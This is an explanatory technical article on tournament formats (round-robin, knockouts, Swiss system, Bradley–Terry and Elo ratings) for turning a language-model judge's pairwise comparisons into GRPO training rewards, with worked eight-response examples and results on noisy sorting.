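# Tournament formats for turning many candidate responses into training rewards for language models

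## From sampled responses to a training reward

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own output. The model writes an answer, a grader gives the answer a number called the reward, and an optimiser adjusts the model so that answers with high rewards become more likely. In mathematics and programming, the grader can be a simple program that checks the final result or runs the code. There is no such check for a travel plan, a research report or a short story, so developers often use a second language model as the grader. The second model can compare answers two at a time, like matches in a tournament. Developers must then decide which answers to compare and how to turn the results into a reward for each answer. Organisers of sport and chess have faced much the same problem since the nineteenth century, and researchers have begun to borrow their formats.

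The model being trained is called the policy. For each prompt, it generates several responses, which differ because it picks each next word partly at random. When the policy is an agent that searches the web or calls other tools, a response includes the full record of those steps and is also called a rollout, trajectory or trace. The N responses to one prompt form a group, and N is often 8. A language model called the judge grades them.

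### What GRPO does with a group

The tournament methods build on group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training models on mathematics. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, call group-relative methods the default way to finetune language models with reinforcement learning. The older standard method, PPO, uses an extra network, about as large as the model being trained, to predict how much reward a response will earn. Training then makes responses that beat the prediction more likely. GRPO drops the extra network and compares each response's reward with the group's average instead.

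Each response i in the group first receives a reward r_i. GRPO then computes its advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_N)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_N)}$$

For example, four responses with rewards 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 have a mean reward of 0.6 and a standard deviation of about 0.22, so their advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in a response is assigned that response's advantage. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely, with a stronger push the further the advantage is from zero. GRPO also limits how far one update can move the policy and penalises drift away from a reference copy of the model, but neither depends on where the rewards came from.

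A response's advantage depends only on how its reward compares with the others in its group. Adding 0.1 to all four rewards, or halving them all, leaves the advantages unchanged. If all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes that this holds however many of the responses were wrong.

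### Scores and comparisons

A judge can supply rewards by scoring each response alone or by comparing two responses side by side. A pointwise score is a number, perhaps between 0 and 1, based on a written list of criteria. In a comparison, the equivalent of a match, the judge picks the better response. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) describes the known weaknesses of both methods. A judge that scores a response alone has no other response to compare it with, so it can miss subtle differences and use its scale inconsistently. The number of comparisons grows quickly as responses are added, and their results can contradict one another. For example, a judge may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which is called a preference cycle. In *Prioritizing the Best* (Jia, Zhang and Jiang, 2026), the judge instead sees all the correct responses to a prompt at once and ranks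 them, with ties allowed. This takes one call per prompt and no tournament.

*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) raises three objections to using pointwise scores as training rewards. First, a score of 0.8 may not mean the same quality on two different prompts. Second, responses to the same prompt may get scores too similar to tell them apart. Third, as training goes on, the policy learns to satisfy the easy criteria, whose scores reach their ceiling, while harder qualities such as insight go unrewarded. The first objection matters less under GRPO, because subtracting the group mean removes any error shared by all responses to a prompt, such as a judge scoring them all 0.1 too high. GRPO cannot remove errors in how a response is scored relative to others in its group, so the case against pointwise scores depends mostly on the other two objections.

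### Bunched scores and small denominators

The fullest version of the argument about similar scores comes from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), whose method, *ArenaRL*, uses tournament rewards to train agents for travel planning and web research. As a policy improves, its responses to a prompt grow more alike, and the judge's scores fall within a narrow band, say 0.8 to 0.9 on a scale that ends at 1. But when the judge scores the same response twice, the two scores still differ as much as before. Once that variation is about as large as the spread of scores within the group, much of the apparent difference in quality is noise, and dividing by a small standard deviation amplifies it. Zhang and colleagues call this discriminative collapse.

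In an invented example, four responses, A to D, have true qualities only 0.01 apart. The judge scores A, B and C exactly right but scores D 0.04 too high.

| Response | True quality | Correct advantage | Judge's score | Advantage GRPO computes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.87 | +1.34 | 0.87 | +0.45 |
| B | 0.86 | +0.45 | 0.86 | −0.45 |
| C | 0.85 | −0.45 | 0.85 | −1.34 |
| D | 0.84 | −1.34 | 0.88 | +1.34 |

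The worst response now gets the strongest encouragement. D's error also raised the group mean above B's reward, so B is pushed down even though the judge scored it without error. In the earlier group, with rewards from 0.9 to 0.3, the same error of 0.04 on the last response moves its advantage only from −1.34 to −1.28.

*RAGEN-2* (2026) gives a general result that explains this example. When advantages are divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, the error in the estimated update has a minimum inversely proportional to the variance of those rewards. For a given amount of noise, a group with a tenth of the standard deviation has a minimum error a hundred times as high. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes an extreme case from recommender systems, where the reward for a suggested item is the share of people who named it. If one of eight responses suggests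 an item that only one person out of 40 named, and the other seven earn no reward, its advantage is about 2.65, the same as if all 40 had named the item. One training run with this reward diverged, but another that also controlled the length of the output did fine, and the paper treats the calculation as a worst case.

*Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) models a judge's score as the true reward plus a random error, which allows a rough estimate of how much harm is done by noise as large as the spread. Suppose the errors are independent and normally distributed, with the same standard deviation as the true qualities in a group of eight. A response whose true quality is one standard deviation above the mean still gets a positive advantage about 86% of the time, and one a quarter of a standard deviation above does so about 61% of the time, so the signal is weak but still useful. However,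 Zhang and colleagues compare the noise with the spread of scores from a single round of judging, which already includes the noise. If the two really are equal, almost none of the spread comes from true differences, and the percentages fall towards 50%. Their illustration covers the group for one example prompt, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how often.

A remedy that takes much less computation than a tournament is to stop dividing by the standard deviation. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) finds that this improves performance when rewards are finely graded and noisy, and makes little difference when they are simply right or wrong. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) reports more stable training without the division when rewards are highly concentrated. In the table above, D's advantage would shrink from +1.34 to +0.015, so the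 group would do little harm. But the order would still be wrong, because dropping the division reduces a bad group's influence without recovering any of the information in it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the update then also gives less weight to hard questions that only a few responses got right.

A tournament is an attempt to recover that information. ArenaRL turns a final ranking into rewards with the formula r = 1 − rank/(N − 1), where the best response has rank 0, and then applies the usual GRPO normalisation. For four responses, the rewards are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, and the advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, the same as in the table. Ranking therefore guarantees that small differences between responses count in full. The whole benefit has to come from the judge ordering responses better when it compares them than when it scores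 them one by one.

Zhang and colleagues appeal to decision theory, where pairwise preferences are reputed to be more stable than numerical ratings, and their policies did much better with tournament rewards than with scores. But Tripathi and colleagues found that adding an irrelevant feature, such as a confident tone, flipped about 35% of pairwise preferences, compared with 9% of those inferred from scores. They also found that judges seldom declared a tie, even between responses designed to be equal in quality. This is a concern when a group's scores are close together, because sometimes the responses are equally good and a tournament will rank them anyway.

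### A reward that depends on the other responses

Tournament rewards also differ from scores in that a response's win rate depends on the other responses in its group. Gao and colleagues point out that the standard justification for subtracting the group mean assumes each reward depends only on its own response. They find that violating this assumption has serious consequences for rewards that encourage variety within a group, but mild ones for win rates. In a group of N responses, GRPO without the division strengthens the win-rate part of the reward by a factor of N/(N − 1), or 8/7 for a group of eight. This matters only if the reward combines win rates with another component, such as a bonus for correct formatting.

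If every response in a group of eight is compared with every other, the eight win rates always add up to 4, however good the responses are. The average reward therefore stays at one half throughout training, and developers can't track progress by watching it rise. So Yang and colleagues use their tournament rewards only to check that nothing has broken, and judge the policy on a separate benchmark.

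### The formats and where they come from

The first international chess tournament, held in London in 1851, was a knockout with sixteen players, in which anyone who lost a match could no longer win the tournament. Pairings were random, and Lionel Kieseritzky, whom later statistical rankings put first in the world at the time, lost in the opening round to the eventual winner, Adolf Anderssen. Seeding prevents this by using a preliminary ranking to keep strong players apart in the early rounds. The next London tournament, in 1862, was a round-robin, in which everyone plays everyone. This format works for small fields, but the first Swiss chess tournament, in 1889, had 74 players and only two days of play, and a round-robin would have taken 73 rounds. Schulz (2020), in *125 years Swiss System*, credits the solution to a schoolteacher, Julius Müller, whose system plays a fixed number of rounds,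 eliminates nobody and pairs players with equal points. The system officially dates from a tournament in Zurich in 1895, though two club historians think Müller tried an early version in 1889. Ratings make it possible to rank players who have met different opponents. The best-known rating system, developed by the physics professor Arpad Elo, adjusts a player's rating after each match according to how far the result differed from what was expected. According to Devriesere, Csató and Goossens (2024), in *Tournament design*, European football leagues mostly use round-robins, tennis uses seeded knockouts, and the Swiss system is used mainly in chess.

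Devriesere and colleagues list four criteria for judging a tournament: how well it reveals the true ranking, whether it treats competitors equally, how exciting it is, and whether everyone always has a reason to play their best. Nobody watches a training run for the excitement. For a reward algorithm three criteria matter most:

- The number of comparisons, since each one costs at least one call to the judge. ArenaRL makes two calls per comparison, with the responses in both orders, because judges tend to favour a position on the page.
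- Ranking fidelity, meaning how closely the final ranking matches the true order. Outside a simulation nobody knows the true order, so Zhang and colleagues use the result of a full round-robin as their gold standard. This is a weaker test, because a round-robin with a biased judge will reproduce the bias.
- Manipulability, or how much a competitor, a coalition or the organiser can gain by means other than better performance.

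### How training differs from sport

Results from sport don't automatically carry over to training, partly because the responses being compared have no track record. A tennis tournament can seed its draw from a year of results, and a chess player's rating may rest on hundreds of games. The policy generates new responses for each prompt, and they are used only in that group, so in practice seeding them requires extra comparisons. ArenaRL generates one response without random sampling as an anchor, compares each of the other N − 1 responses with it, and uses the results to seed a knockout tournament.

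The tournaments are also small. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 responses per question, but it scored them with a trained reward model. With a language model as judge, Yang and colleagues and Jia and colleagues use eight responses, and Zhang and colleagues use eight or sixteen. A full round-robin among eight responses takes only 28 comparisons, so the Swiss system saves much less here than it does with 74 chess players, where a full round-robin would be impractical. The savings still matter because a training run repeats the tournament for every prompt, and the judge may have to read two long research reports for each comparison.

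Sports tournaments are mainly meant to identify the winner, but GRPO uses every place in the ranking. In a group of eight with rewards based on rank, the top response has an advantage of +1.53 and the bottom one −1.53. Training encourages the top four responses and discourages the bottom four. A format that reliably finds the best response but orders the rest poorly would waste most of the information GRPO can use.

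Finally, all the uncertainty in a comparison between responses comes from the judge. Chess players can blunder or have a bad day, but responses are finished texts that don't change from match to match. Some of the judge's errors are random and will average out over more comparisons, but others are systematic. Zhang and colleagues count a preference for length among the faults of pointwise judging, but a judge with that preference will also favour the longer response in comparisons. Because the same judge decides every match, no choice of pairings can remove this bias.

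## The formats worked through on eight responses

The examples use eight responses, ranked from A (best) to H (worst), and a judge that always prefers the better of two. No real judge is this reliable, but using a perfect one means that any mistake in the final order comes from the format. Where a format needs a random draw, the first round pairs A with B, C with H, D with G and E with F. The counts are of comparisons, so a judge that reads each pair in both orders needs twice as many calls.

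### Round-robin and anchor

A round-robin takes N(N − 1)/2 comparisons, or 28 for a group of eight. Each response's score is its win rate, which is its wins divided by N − 1. A wins all seven matches, B wins six, and so on down to H, which wins none. The win rates fall in equal steps from 1 to 0, exactly like the rewards Zhang and colleagues assign to ranks. A to D get advantages of +1.53, +1.09, +0.65 and +0.22, and E to H get −0.22, −0.65, −1.09 and −1.53.

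Comparing every other response with a single anchor takes N − 1 comparisons, or seven here. Suppose the anchor is D. Then A, B and C win, E to H lose, and the results don't distinguish the responses within either set. If a win counts 1, a loss 0 and the anchor one half, the advantages are +1.21 for A, B and C, +0.13 for D and −0.94 for the rest. These advantages are crude, but their signs are right because D is near the middle of the ranking. If the anchor were A, the other seven would all lose. A would get +2.65 and the rest −0.38 each, so training would discourage B as much as H.

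Zhang and colleagues get a full order from seven comparisons by having the judge score both responses in each pair. They rank the anchor by the average of its seven scores and every other response by its single score. A, B and C are therefore scored in three separate judgements, which is close to pointwise scoring with a reference text. Zhang and colleagues accept that this loses resolution, because the judge never sees two non-anchor responses together.

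### Knockouts

Every knockout match removes one response, so finding a winner takes N − 1 matches, which is again seven. With the draw above, A beats B, C beats H, D beats G and E beats F. A beats E and C beats D in the semi-finals, and A beats C in the final. The win counts are 3 for A, 2 for C, 1 each for D and E, and 0 for the other four. Using these counts directly as rewards gives advantages of +2.02 for A, +1.07 for C, +0.12 for D and E, and −0.83 for the rest.

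B, the second-best response, gets −0.83, the same as H, because it met A in the first round, while E, a worse response than B, is slightly encouraged. In *Reaper Tournament System*, Pham Hoang Bao, Xiong and Iida (2018) ran an error-free knockout of eight competitors through all 40,320 possible draws. The best competitor always won, but the second-best reached the final in only 57% of draws and lost in the first round in 14%.

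Seeding is meant to prevent this. Zhang and colleagues seed the responses with an anchor round, which adds seven comparisons for a total of 14. The top seed then plays the bottom seed, the second plays the seventh, and so on. If the anchor round ranks the responses correctly, A and B cannot meet before the final, and B receives its +1.07.

Even with perfect seeding, the results of an eight-response knockout settle only first and second place. The two losing semi-finalists are tied, and so are the four quarter-final losers, so six of the eight places need a tie-break. Zhang and colleagues break these ties with the average score the judge gave each response in its matches so far. Those matches were against different opponents, so if the judge scores a response more generously beside a weak opponent, the ranking again depends partly on the draw. It is also a little awkward that a method designed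 to avoid absolute scores relies on them for most of the ranking.

Double elimination removes a response only after its second loss. First-time losers drop into a lower bracket, whose survivor meets the unbeaten response in the final. Seven responses must lose twice and the winner loses at most once, so the tournament takes 14 matches, or 15 if the winner loses one. In the example, B loses its first match to A but then beats F, D, E and C in the lower bracket and finishes second. D loses to C and then to B, and shares fifth place with G. E finishes fourth.

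Pham Hoang Bao and colleagues found that, over all possible draws, error-free double elimination always placed the top two correctly and got third place right 86% of the time. They also propose the reaper tournament, which repeatedly finds and removes the weakest remaining competitor. It ranked all eight correctly in every draw, with 15 to 17 matches. So if the judge made no errors, the 28 comparisons in a round-robin would be far more than needed. The case for the extra comparisons is that they limit the damage from a wrong result.

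### The Swiss system

The international chess federation's *Basic Rules for Swiss Systems* (FIDE, 2025) require organisers to announce the number of rounds beforehand and forbid any pair from meeting twice. *Improving Ranking Quality and Fairness in Swiss-System Chess Tournaments* (2021) gives the usual minimum for N players as log₂ N rounds, rounded up, which ensures that a player who wins every match finishes alone in first place. For eight responses, that means three rounds of four matches, or 12 comparisons. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses five rounds, or 20 comparisons, to train coding agents.

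With eight responses, the Swiss system needs 12 comparisons and the seeded knockout of Zhang and colleagues needs 14. They list the number of comparisons as N log N for the Swiss system and 2N − 2 for the knockout, which suggests the opposite order, but N log N describes how the number grows and is not an exact count. With 16 responses the Swiss system does need more, 32 against 30, and the gap widens as N increases.

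Sometimes no pairing avoids rematches and gives every response an opponent with the same number of wins. Csató and Sziklai (2026), in *The efficacy-competitiveness frontier in the Swiss system*, therefore choose the pairing without rematches that has the smallest sum of squared differences between opponents' scores. Eight responses can be split into four pairs in only 105 ways, so a program can try them all.

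In the first round, A, C, D and E win their matches. In the second, A beats E and C beats D, while among the first-round losers B beats F and G beats H. A and C now have two wins each, B, D, E and G have one each, and F and H have none. In the third round, A beats C, B beats D, E beats G and F beats H.

| Response | Opponents | Wins | Opponents' wins added up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, E, C | 3 | 6 |
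| B | A, F, D | 2 | 5 |
| E | F, A, G | 2 | 5 |
| C | H, D, A | 2 | 4 |
| D | G, C, B | 1 | 5 |
| F | E, B, H | 1 | 4 |
| G | D, H, E | 1 | 3 |
| H | C, G, F | 0 | 4 |

If the judge never declares a tie, the win counts are always 3, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 0, however the responses are paired. Responses with 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins get advantages of +1.73, +0.58, −0.58 and −1.73 respectively. Even if ties were allowed, at least two of the eight responses would share a score. *On the ranking of a Swiss system chess team tournament* (2015) points out that c rounds with half-points allow only 2c + 1 different scores, which is seven for three rounds.

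The last column of the table is the Buchholz score, which separates responses with equal wins. FIDE's *Tie-Break Regulations* (2024) define it as the sum of a participant's opponents' scores. It is meant to rank two wins against strong opponents above two wins against weak ones. It can be calculated only after the opponents have finished their own matches.

Here the tie-break only partly helps. It correctly puts D ahead of F and G, but it leaves B and E tied and puts C, the third-best response, behind E, the fifth-best. C lost only to A, but it falls behind because it was assigned H as its first opponent, and H won nothing. Pham Hoang Bao and colleagues found that three error-free Swiss rounds always identified the best and the worst of eight competitors, but placed each of the other six correctly in only 33% to 62% of draws. The paper leaves the choice of tie-break to the organiser, so those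 figures may not apply exactly to Buchholz.

### Repeated knockouts in small groups

Yang and colleagues run several knockout tournaments to reduce the effect of luck. They shuffle the responses, divide them into small groups and have the judge pick a fixed number of winners from each group. Each winner gets one point and advances, and the rounds continue until few enough responses remain. They repeat the tournament M times with a new shuffle each time, and add up each response's points.

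With groups of two, each repeat is an ordinary knockout of seven comparisons. Four repeats take 28 comparisons, as many as a full round-robin, and the eight repeats that Yang and colleagues also tried take 56. With groups of four and two winners from each, a repeat takes only three calls: two to reduce eight responses to four, and one to reduce four to two. But the judge has to read four responses in each call.

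Repeating the knockout enough times ranks the responses correctly, but it still rewards the winner far more than the rest. With an error-free judge, A earns three points every time. Averaged over all draws, B earns about 1.43 points per knockout, C 1.00, D 0.69, E 0.46, F 0.29, G 0.14 and H none. A's advantage is then +2.32, against +0.61 for B, and D's is −0.21 even though D is in the better half of the group.

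With groups of four, however, the top two responses, A and B, always tie if the judge makes no errors. Each finishes in the top two of its first group and again in the last group, so each scores two points in every repeat.

### Bradley–Terry strengths

Counting wins treats all wins alike. The Bradley–Terry model gives each response i a strength β_i and makes its chance of beating response j depend on the difference:

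$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma(\beta_i - \beta_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_i - \beta_j)}}$$

Two responses of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning. The stronger response has a 73% chance if the difference in strength is 1, and 88% if it is 2. Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the observed results most probable. A win over a strong opponent raises a response's strength more than a win over a weak one, and the responses don't all need to have played the same opponents.

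Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) use the model for this reason in *Reasoning Arena*. They train language models on mathematics and code, and compare each response with only a few others. They argue that a raw win rate then depends on which opponents a response met as well as how good it is.

The plain version has a serious flaw in small tournaments. If a response wins all its matches, raising its strength always makes the results more probable, so the best-fitting strength is infinite. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact condition for finite strengths, which goes back to a 1957 result by Ford. However the competitors are divided into two groups, each group must have at least one win over the other. Knockouts never meet this condition because they always end with an unbeaten winner, even when the judge makes errors. The same is true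 of three-round Swiss tournaments of eight if the judge declares no ties.

The usual remedy is a penalty on large strengths. If each pair (i, j) below is a match that i won, the fitted strengths are those that minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\beta) = -\sum_{(i,j)} \log \sigma(\beta_i - \beta_j) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i \beta_i^2$$

The first term gets smaller as the model fits the results better, and the second pulls every strength towards zero. The penalty is equivalent to assuming in advance that strengths follow a normal distribution around zero. The larger λ is, the more evidence it takes to move a strength away from zero. Zhou and colleagues set λ to 1 but enter each match twice, once from each side, so each result counts twice.

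With their settings and each win counted in full, the twelve Swiss results give strengths of about 1.5 for A, 0.55 for B, 0.49 for E and 0.41 for C. The fit correctly breaks the tie between B and E, and it separates D, F and G, which all have one win. But it can use only the matches that were scheduled, and it still puts E above C because the two never met and C's easy win over H counts for little.

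Both teams also let the judge express more than a win. Zhou and colleagues count a tie as half a win for each side and can set a win to less than 1, which in effect treats every verdict as slightly uncertain. Wu and colleagues ask whether a preference is slight, clear or strong, and multiply the match's term in the sum by 1, 2 or 3. Neither change helps with preference cycles, because the model places all responses on a single scale. If three responses beat each other in a cycle and have no other matches, they all get the same strength.

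### Elo ratings

Elo's method uses nearly the same formula for the chance of winning, but it updates the ratings match by match. Before a match, the expected score of response i against response j is

$$E_i = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}$$

where R is the current rating. The update after the match is

$$R_i \leftarrow R_i + K(S_i - E_i)$$

S_i is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, and K sets the largest possible rating change. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) tests ways of choosing pairs for human raters. It prints the first formula with e in place of 10, but the 64% chance of winning it gives for a 100-point lead matches the standard version with 10.

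The final ratings depend on the order of the matches. Suppose A, B and C each start at 1000 points with K = 32, A beats B, and B beats C. If A beats B first, A rises to 1016 and B falls to 984. B then beats C as a slight underdog, gains 16.7 points and ends at 1000.7. If B beats C first, B rises to 1016, then loses 16.7 points to A and ends at 999.3.

Giving recent games more weight makes sense for chess players, who improve and decline, but it is an unwanted side effect when comparing finished texts. Bradley–Terry avoids it by fitting all the results at once.

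Elo also adds nothing to the Swiss tournament in the example. All eight responses start with the same rating, and each round pairs responses with identical records and therefore identical ratings. Every expected score is 0.5, so the winner of each match gains 16 points and the loser drops 16. The final ratings are 1048 for A, 1016 for B, C and E, 984 for D, F and G, and 952 for H, which are the win counts on another scale. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos warn that a pure Swiss tournament among unrated items can produce scores in discrete clumps. One remedy they try is to begin with some rounds of random pairs.

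### From results to rewards

There are three common ways to turn a finished tournament into rewards. Zhang and colleagues spread the ranks evenly from 1 to 0. Yang and colleagues take each response's points s_i and rescale them within the group:

$$r_i = \frac{s_i - \min_j s_j}{\max_j s_j - \min_j s_j}$$

They also add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when all responses in a group have equal points. Zhou and colleagues rescale their fitted strengths to between 0 and 1 in the same way.

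GRPO ignores the scale of the rewards, so the rescaling affects the advantages only when the reward has a second component. Yang and colleagues add 1 for a response in the required format and 0 otherwise, so a formatting failure lowers the reward by the same amount as finishing last instead of first in the tournament.

The spacing between rewards, by contrast, survives GRPO's normalisation. These are the advantages in the example, with B and E sharing second and third place in the Buchholz column:

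| Response | Round-robin | One knockout | Many knockouts | Swiss, wins | Swiss, Buchholz | Swiss, Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.53 | +2.02 | +2.32 | +1.73 | +1.54 | +1.77 |
| B | +1.09 | −0.83 | +0.61 | +0.58 | +0.88 | +0.63 |
| C | +0.65 | +1.07 | +0.14 | +0.58 | +0.22 | +0.47 |
| D | +0.22 | +0.12 | −0.21 | −0.58 | −0.22 | −0.42 |
| E | −0.22 | +0.12 | −0.46 | +0.58 | +0.88 | +0.57 |
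| F | −0.65 | −0.83 | −0.64 | −0.58 | −0.66 | −0.58 |
| G | −1.09 | −0.83 | −0.80 | −0.58 | −1.10 | −0.78 |
| H | −1.53 | −0.83 | −0.96 | −1.73 | −1.54 | −1.67 |

The most harmful error is in the single knockout, which discourages the second-best response. All three Swiss columns swap the signs of D and E, which are neighbours in the true order. That may do little harm if the two are nearly equal in quality, but it would do harm if D were much better. The Buchholz tie-break is not a clear improvement on plain wins here, because it shrinks D's undeserved penalty from −0.58 to −0.22 but raises E's undeserved reward from +0.58 to +0.88.

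Even the round-robin column would be the same whether A were brilliant and H unusable or all eight responses were nearly indistinguishable. Ranks also don't reflect uneven gaps in quality. If A were excellent and the other seven almost equally bad, accurate scores would give A an advantage of about +2.65 and each of the others about −0.38. Ranks would give B +1.09, so training would encourage a bad response because it was very slightly better than six other bad ones.

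Fitting strengths mostly doesn't solve this with so few comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model places two responses close together when each sometimes beats the other, which never happens if the judge compares each pair once and makes no errors. Whatever the true gaps, fitting the model to the full round-robin with the same penalty gives advantages of ±1.56, ±1.06, ±0.62 and ±0.20, almost the same as plain ranks. Measuring the gaps requires the judge to declare ties, report how strong its preferences are, or compare the same pair several times. Even then, GRPO's division by the standard deviation removes the overall spread and keeps only the relative sizes of the gaps.

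Wu and colleagues treat the middle of the ranking more cautiously. They use comparisons only to add a small correction to a pass-or-fail reward. They standardise the fitted strengths within the set of responses being compared, and any response within half a standard deviation of the mean gets a correction of zero. For the others, they pass the distance beyond that threshold through a function that flattens out for large values, centre the results and rescale them so that the largest has an absolute value of 1. In their main setting, they then multiply these corrections by 0.15.

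For the strengths from the Swiss example, this gives A +1, B +0.22, E +0.10, F −0.03, G −0.38 and H −0.91 before the final multiplication, while C and D get exactly zero. Zero fits the evidence for D rather well, whereas the other Swiss columns push D down. Wu and colleagues also use a version of the advantage that skips the division by the standard deviation, so the correction stays small. But because they standardise first, whether a response passes the threshold depends on its position among its rivals, and the winner among nearly identical responses would still get the full correction.

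### Which matches can run at the same time

A round-robin among eight chess players takes seven rounds because nobody can play two games at once, but a judge running in parallel can compare one response with the other seven at the same time. The length of a tournament therefore depends mainly on how often the organiser must wait for results before choosing the next pairs, rather than on the number of comparisons.

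| Format | Comparisons for N responses | For N = 8 | Successive stages for N = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round-robin | N(N − 1)/2 | 28 | 1 |
| Anchor | N − 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Plain knockout | N − 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Knockout seeded by an anchor round | 2N − 2 | 14 | 4 |
| Double elimination | 2N − 2, or one more | 14 or 15 | 6 or 7 |
| Swiss, log₂ N rounds | (N/2) log₂ N | 12 | 3 |
| M repeated knockouts in pairs | M(N − 1) | 7M | 3 |

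With enough judges running in parallel, a round-robin takes only as long as one comparison. Double elimination uses about half as many comparisons but takes at least six times as long. The repeated knockouts still take only three stages, or two with groups of four, because no repeat depends on the result of another.

Bradley–Terry and Elo calculate ratings from results and do not by themselves require one match to finish before another starts. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos point out that random pairs can all be generated before judging begins, whereas Swiss pairings depend on the results of each round. Any method that uses current ratings to pick the next match also has to wait for earlier results.

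Some training systems generate responses continuously, and a long response can arrive well after the others. In a round-robin, it still needs seven comparisons, and Zhou and colleagues warn that with a limited budget for judging, the backlog leaves the training data out of date. Their schedule avoids most of the backlog by comparing each new response with only three that have already arrived.

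## What mathematics says about comparisons, errors and rewards

### How many results an order needs

Eight responses can be ranked in 8! = 40,320 different orders. Each comparison ends in a win or a loss, so 15 comparisons have 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible combinations of results, fewer than the number of orders. Even with a perfect judge, therefore, no schedule with fewer than 16 comparisons can always identify the full order. Merge insertion, a sorting method from 1959, can do it with at most 16. A three-round Swiss tournament has 12 comparisons, which can distinguish at most 4,096 orders, about a tenth of the total.

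Merge insertion needs so few comparisons because it chooses each one based on earlier results. A schedule fixed in advance needs all 28 to guarantee the correct order. If it leaves out a pair who are neighbours in the true order, swapping those two would leave every other result unchanged. Under any schedule, neighbours have to meet before their order is certain. In the Swiss example, B never met C, D never met E and F never met G, so the results alone could not settle those places, whatever the tie-break.

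The bound is lower when the judge has more possible verdicts. If the judge can also declare a tie, there are three possible verdicts and the same counting gives ten comparisons. With the six verdicts that Wu and colleagues use (a slight, clear or strong preference for either side), the count gives six, but linking eight responses together takes at least seven comparisons. These are best cases, because a verdict carries much information only if it is hard to predict. Allowing ties therefore adds little when the judge almost never declares one.

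Scores carry the most information, since eight exact scores would order the group without any comparisons, but real scores are noisy. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, ran tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and found that people's comparisons were less noisy than their scores and usually quicker to collect. Each comparison also gave less information, so neither method is always better. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) proves that, for equal and sufficiently large budgets, adding measurements reduces the error of both methods at the same rate. Which method is better then depends on how noisy each is, not on the number of items or measurements, so if a judge's scores beat its comparisons for a large group, adding more responses is no reason to switch.

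### What errors do to a ranking

Suppose the judge gives the wrong verdict with probability ε, independently each time. A single result then carries at most

$$I(\varepsilon) = 1 + \varepsilon\log_2\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$$

bits of information, while the full order of eight responses takes log₂ 40,320 ≈ 15.3 bits. At a 10% error rate each result carries 0.53 bits, so all 28 matches of a round-robin carry at most 14.9, just short of what the order needs. At 20% they carry at most 7.8 bits, about half. A round-robin can still rank responses usefully with such a judge, but nobody should expect every place to be right.

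Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, worked out exactly how many comparisons a full order takes when the number of items n is large and the organiser may repeat a pair as often as needed:

$$\left(\frac{1}{I(\varepsilon)} + \frac{1}{(1-2\varepsilon)\log_2\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}}\right) n\log_2 n$$

The first term accounts for the comparisons needed to collect enough information to place every item. The second accounts for those needed to make sure that no two neighbours are in the wrong order. The bracket equals 1 for a perfect judge, about 2.3 at a 10% error rate, 4.4 at 20% and 10.5 at 30%. A more accurate judge can therefore reduce the number of comparisons more than a better format does.

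Finding one item in a ranking sometimes takes far fewer comparisons than sorting the whole list. In *Computing with Noisy Information*, Feige, Raghavan and colleagues (1994) studied how many comparisons are needed if the answer may be wrong with probability at most Q. Sorting N items takes on the order of N log(N/Q) comparisons, but finding the best one takes only N log(1/Q). Finding the K-th best takes N log(m/Q), where m is the smaller of K and N − K. The middle item therefore takes the most comparisons, as many as sorting up to a constant factor. This is a problem for GRPO, because the advantage changes sign in the middle of the group.

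Both results assume that the organiser can compare the same pair again and get an independent verdict, but a language model with a systematic bias will repeat its mistake. Braverman and Mossel (2007), in *Noisy sorting without resampling*, study the case where each pair is compared only once, with a noisy result. When the number of items, n, is large, the true order cannot be recovered, because the only direct evidence about any two neighbours is one unreliable verdict. But with high probability, the order that contradicts the fewest results misplaces items by at most a constant number of positions on average, and no item by more than a constant multiple of log n. The constants in the proof are far too large to guarantee anything for eight responses. The result also requires errors to be independent from one pair to another, so it does not cover a judge that consistently favours longer responses.

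### Compounding and averaging

In a knockout, one misjudged match can eliminate the best response. If that response wins each match with probability p, it wins a knockout of 2^m responses with probability p^m. With p = 0.8, it wins only 51% of the time in a field of eight and 41% in a field of sixteen.

Ryvkin (2005), in *The Predictive Power of Noisy Elimination Tournaments*, asked whether seeding helps the best player win. Seeding tends to make no difference when noise is very small or very large, so it matters only in between. With very little noise, the best player wins from anywhere in the draw, and with a great deal, the results are close to coin tosses. This applies only to first place, since seeding affects how the second-best response places even when the judge makes no errors.

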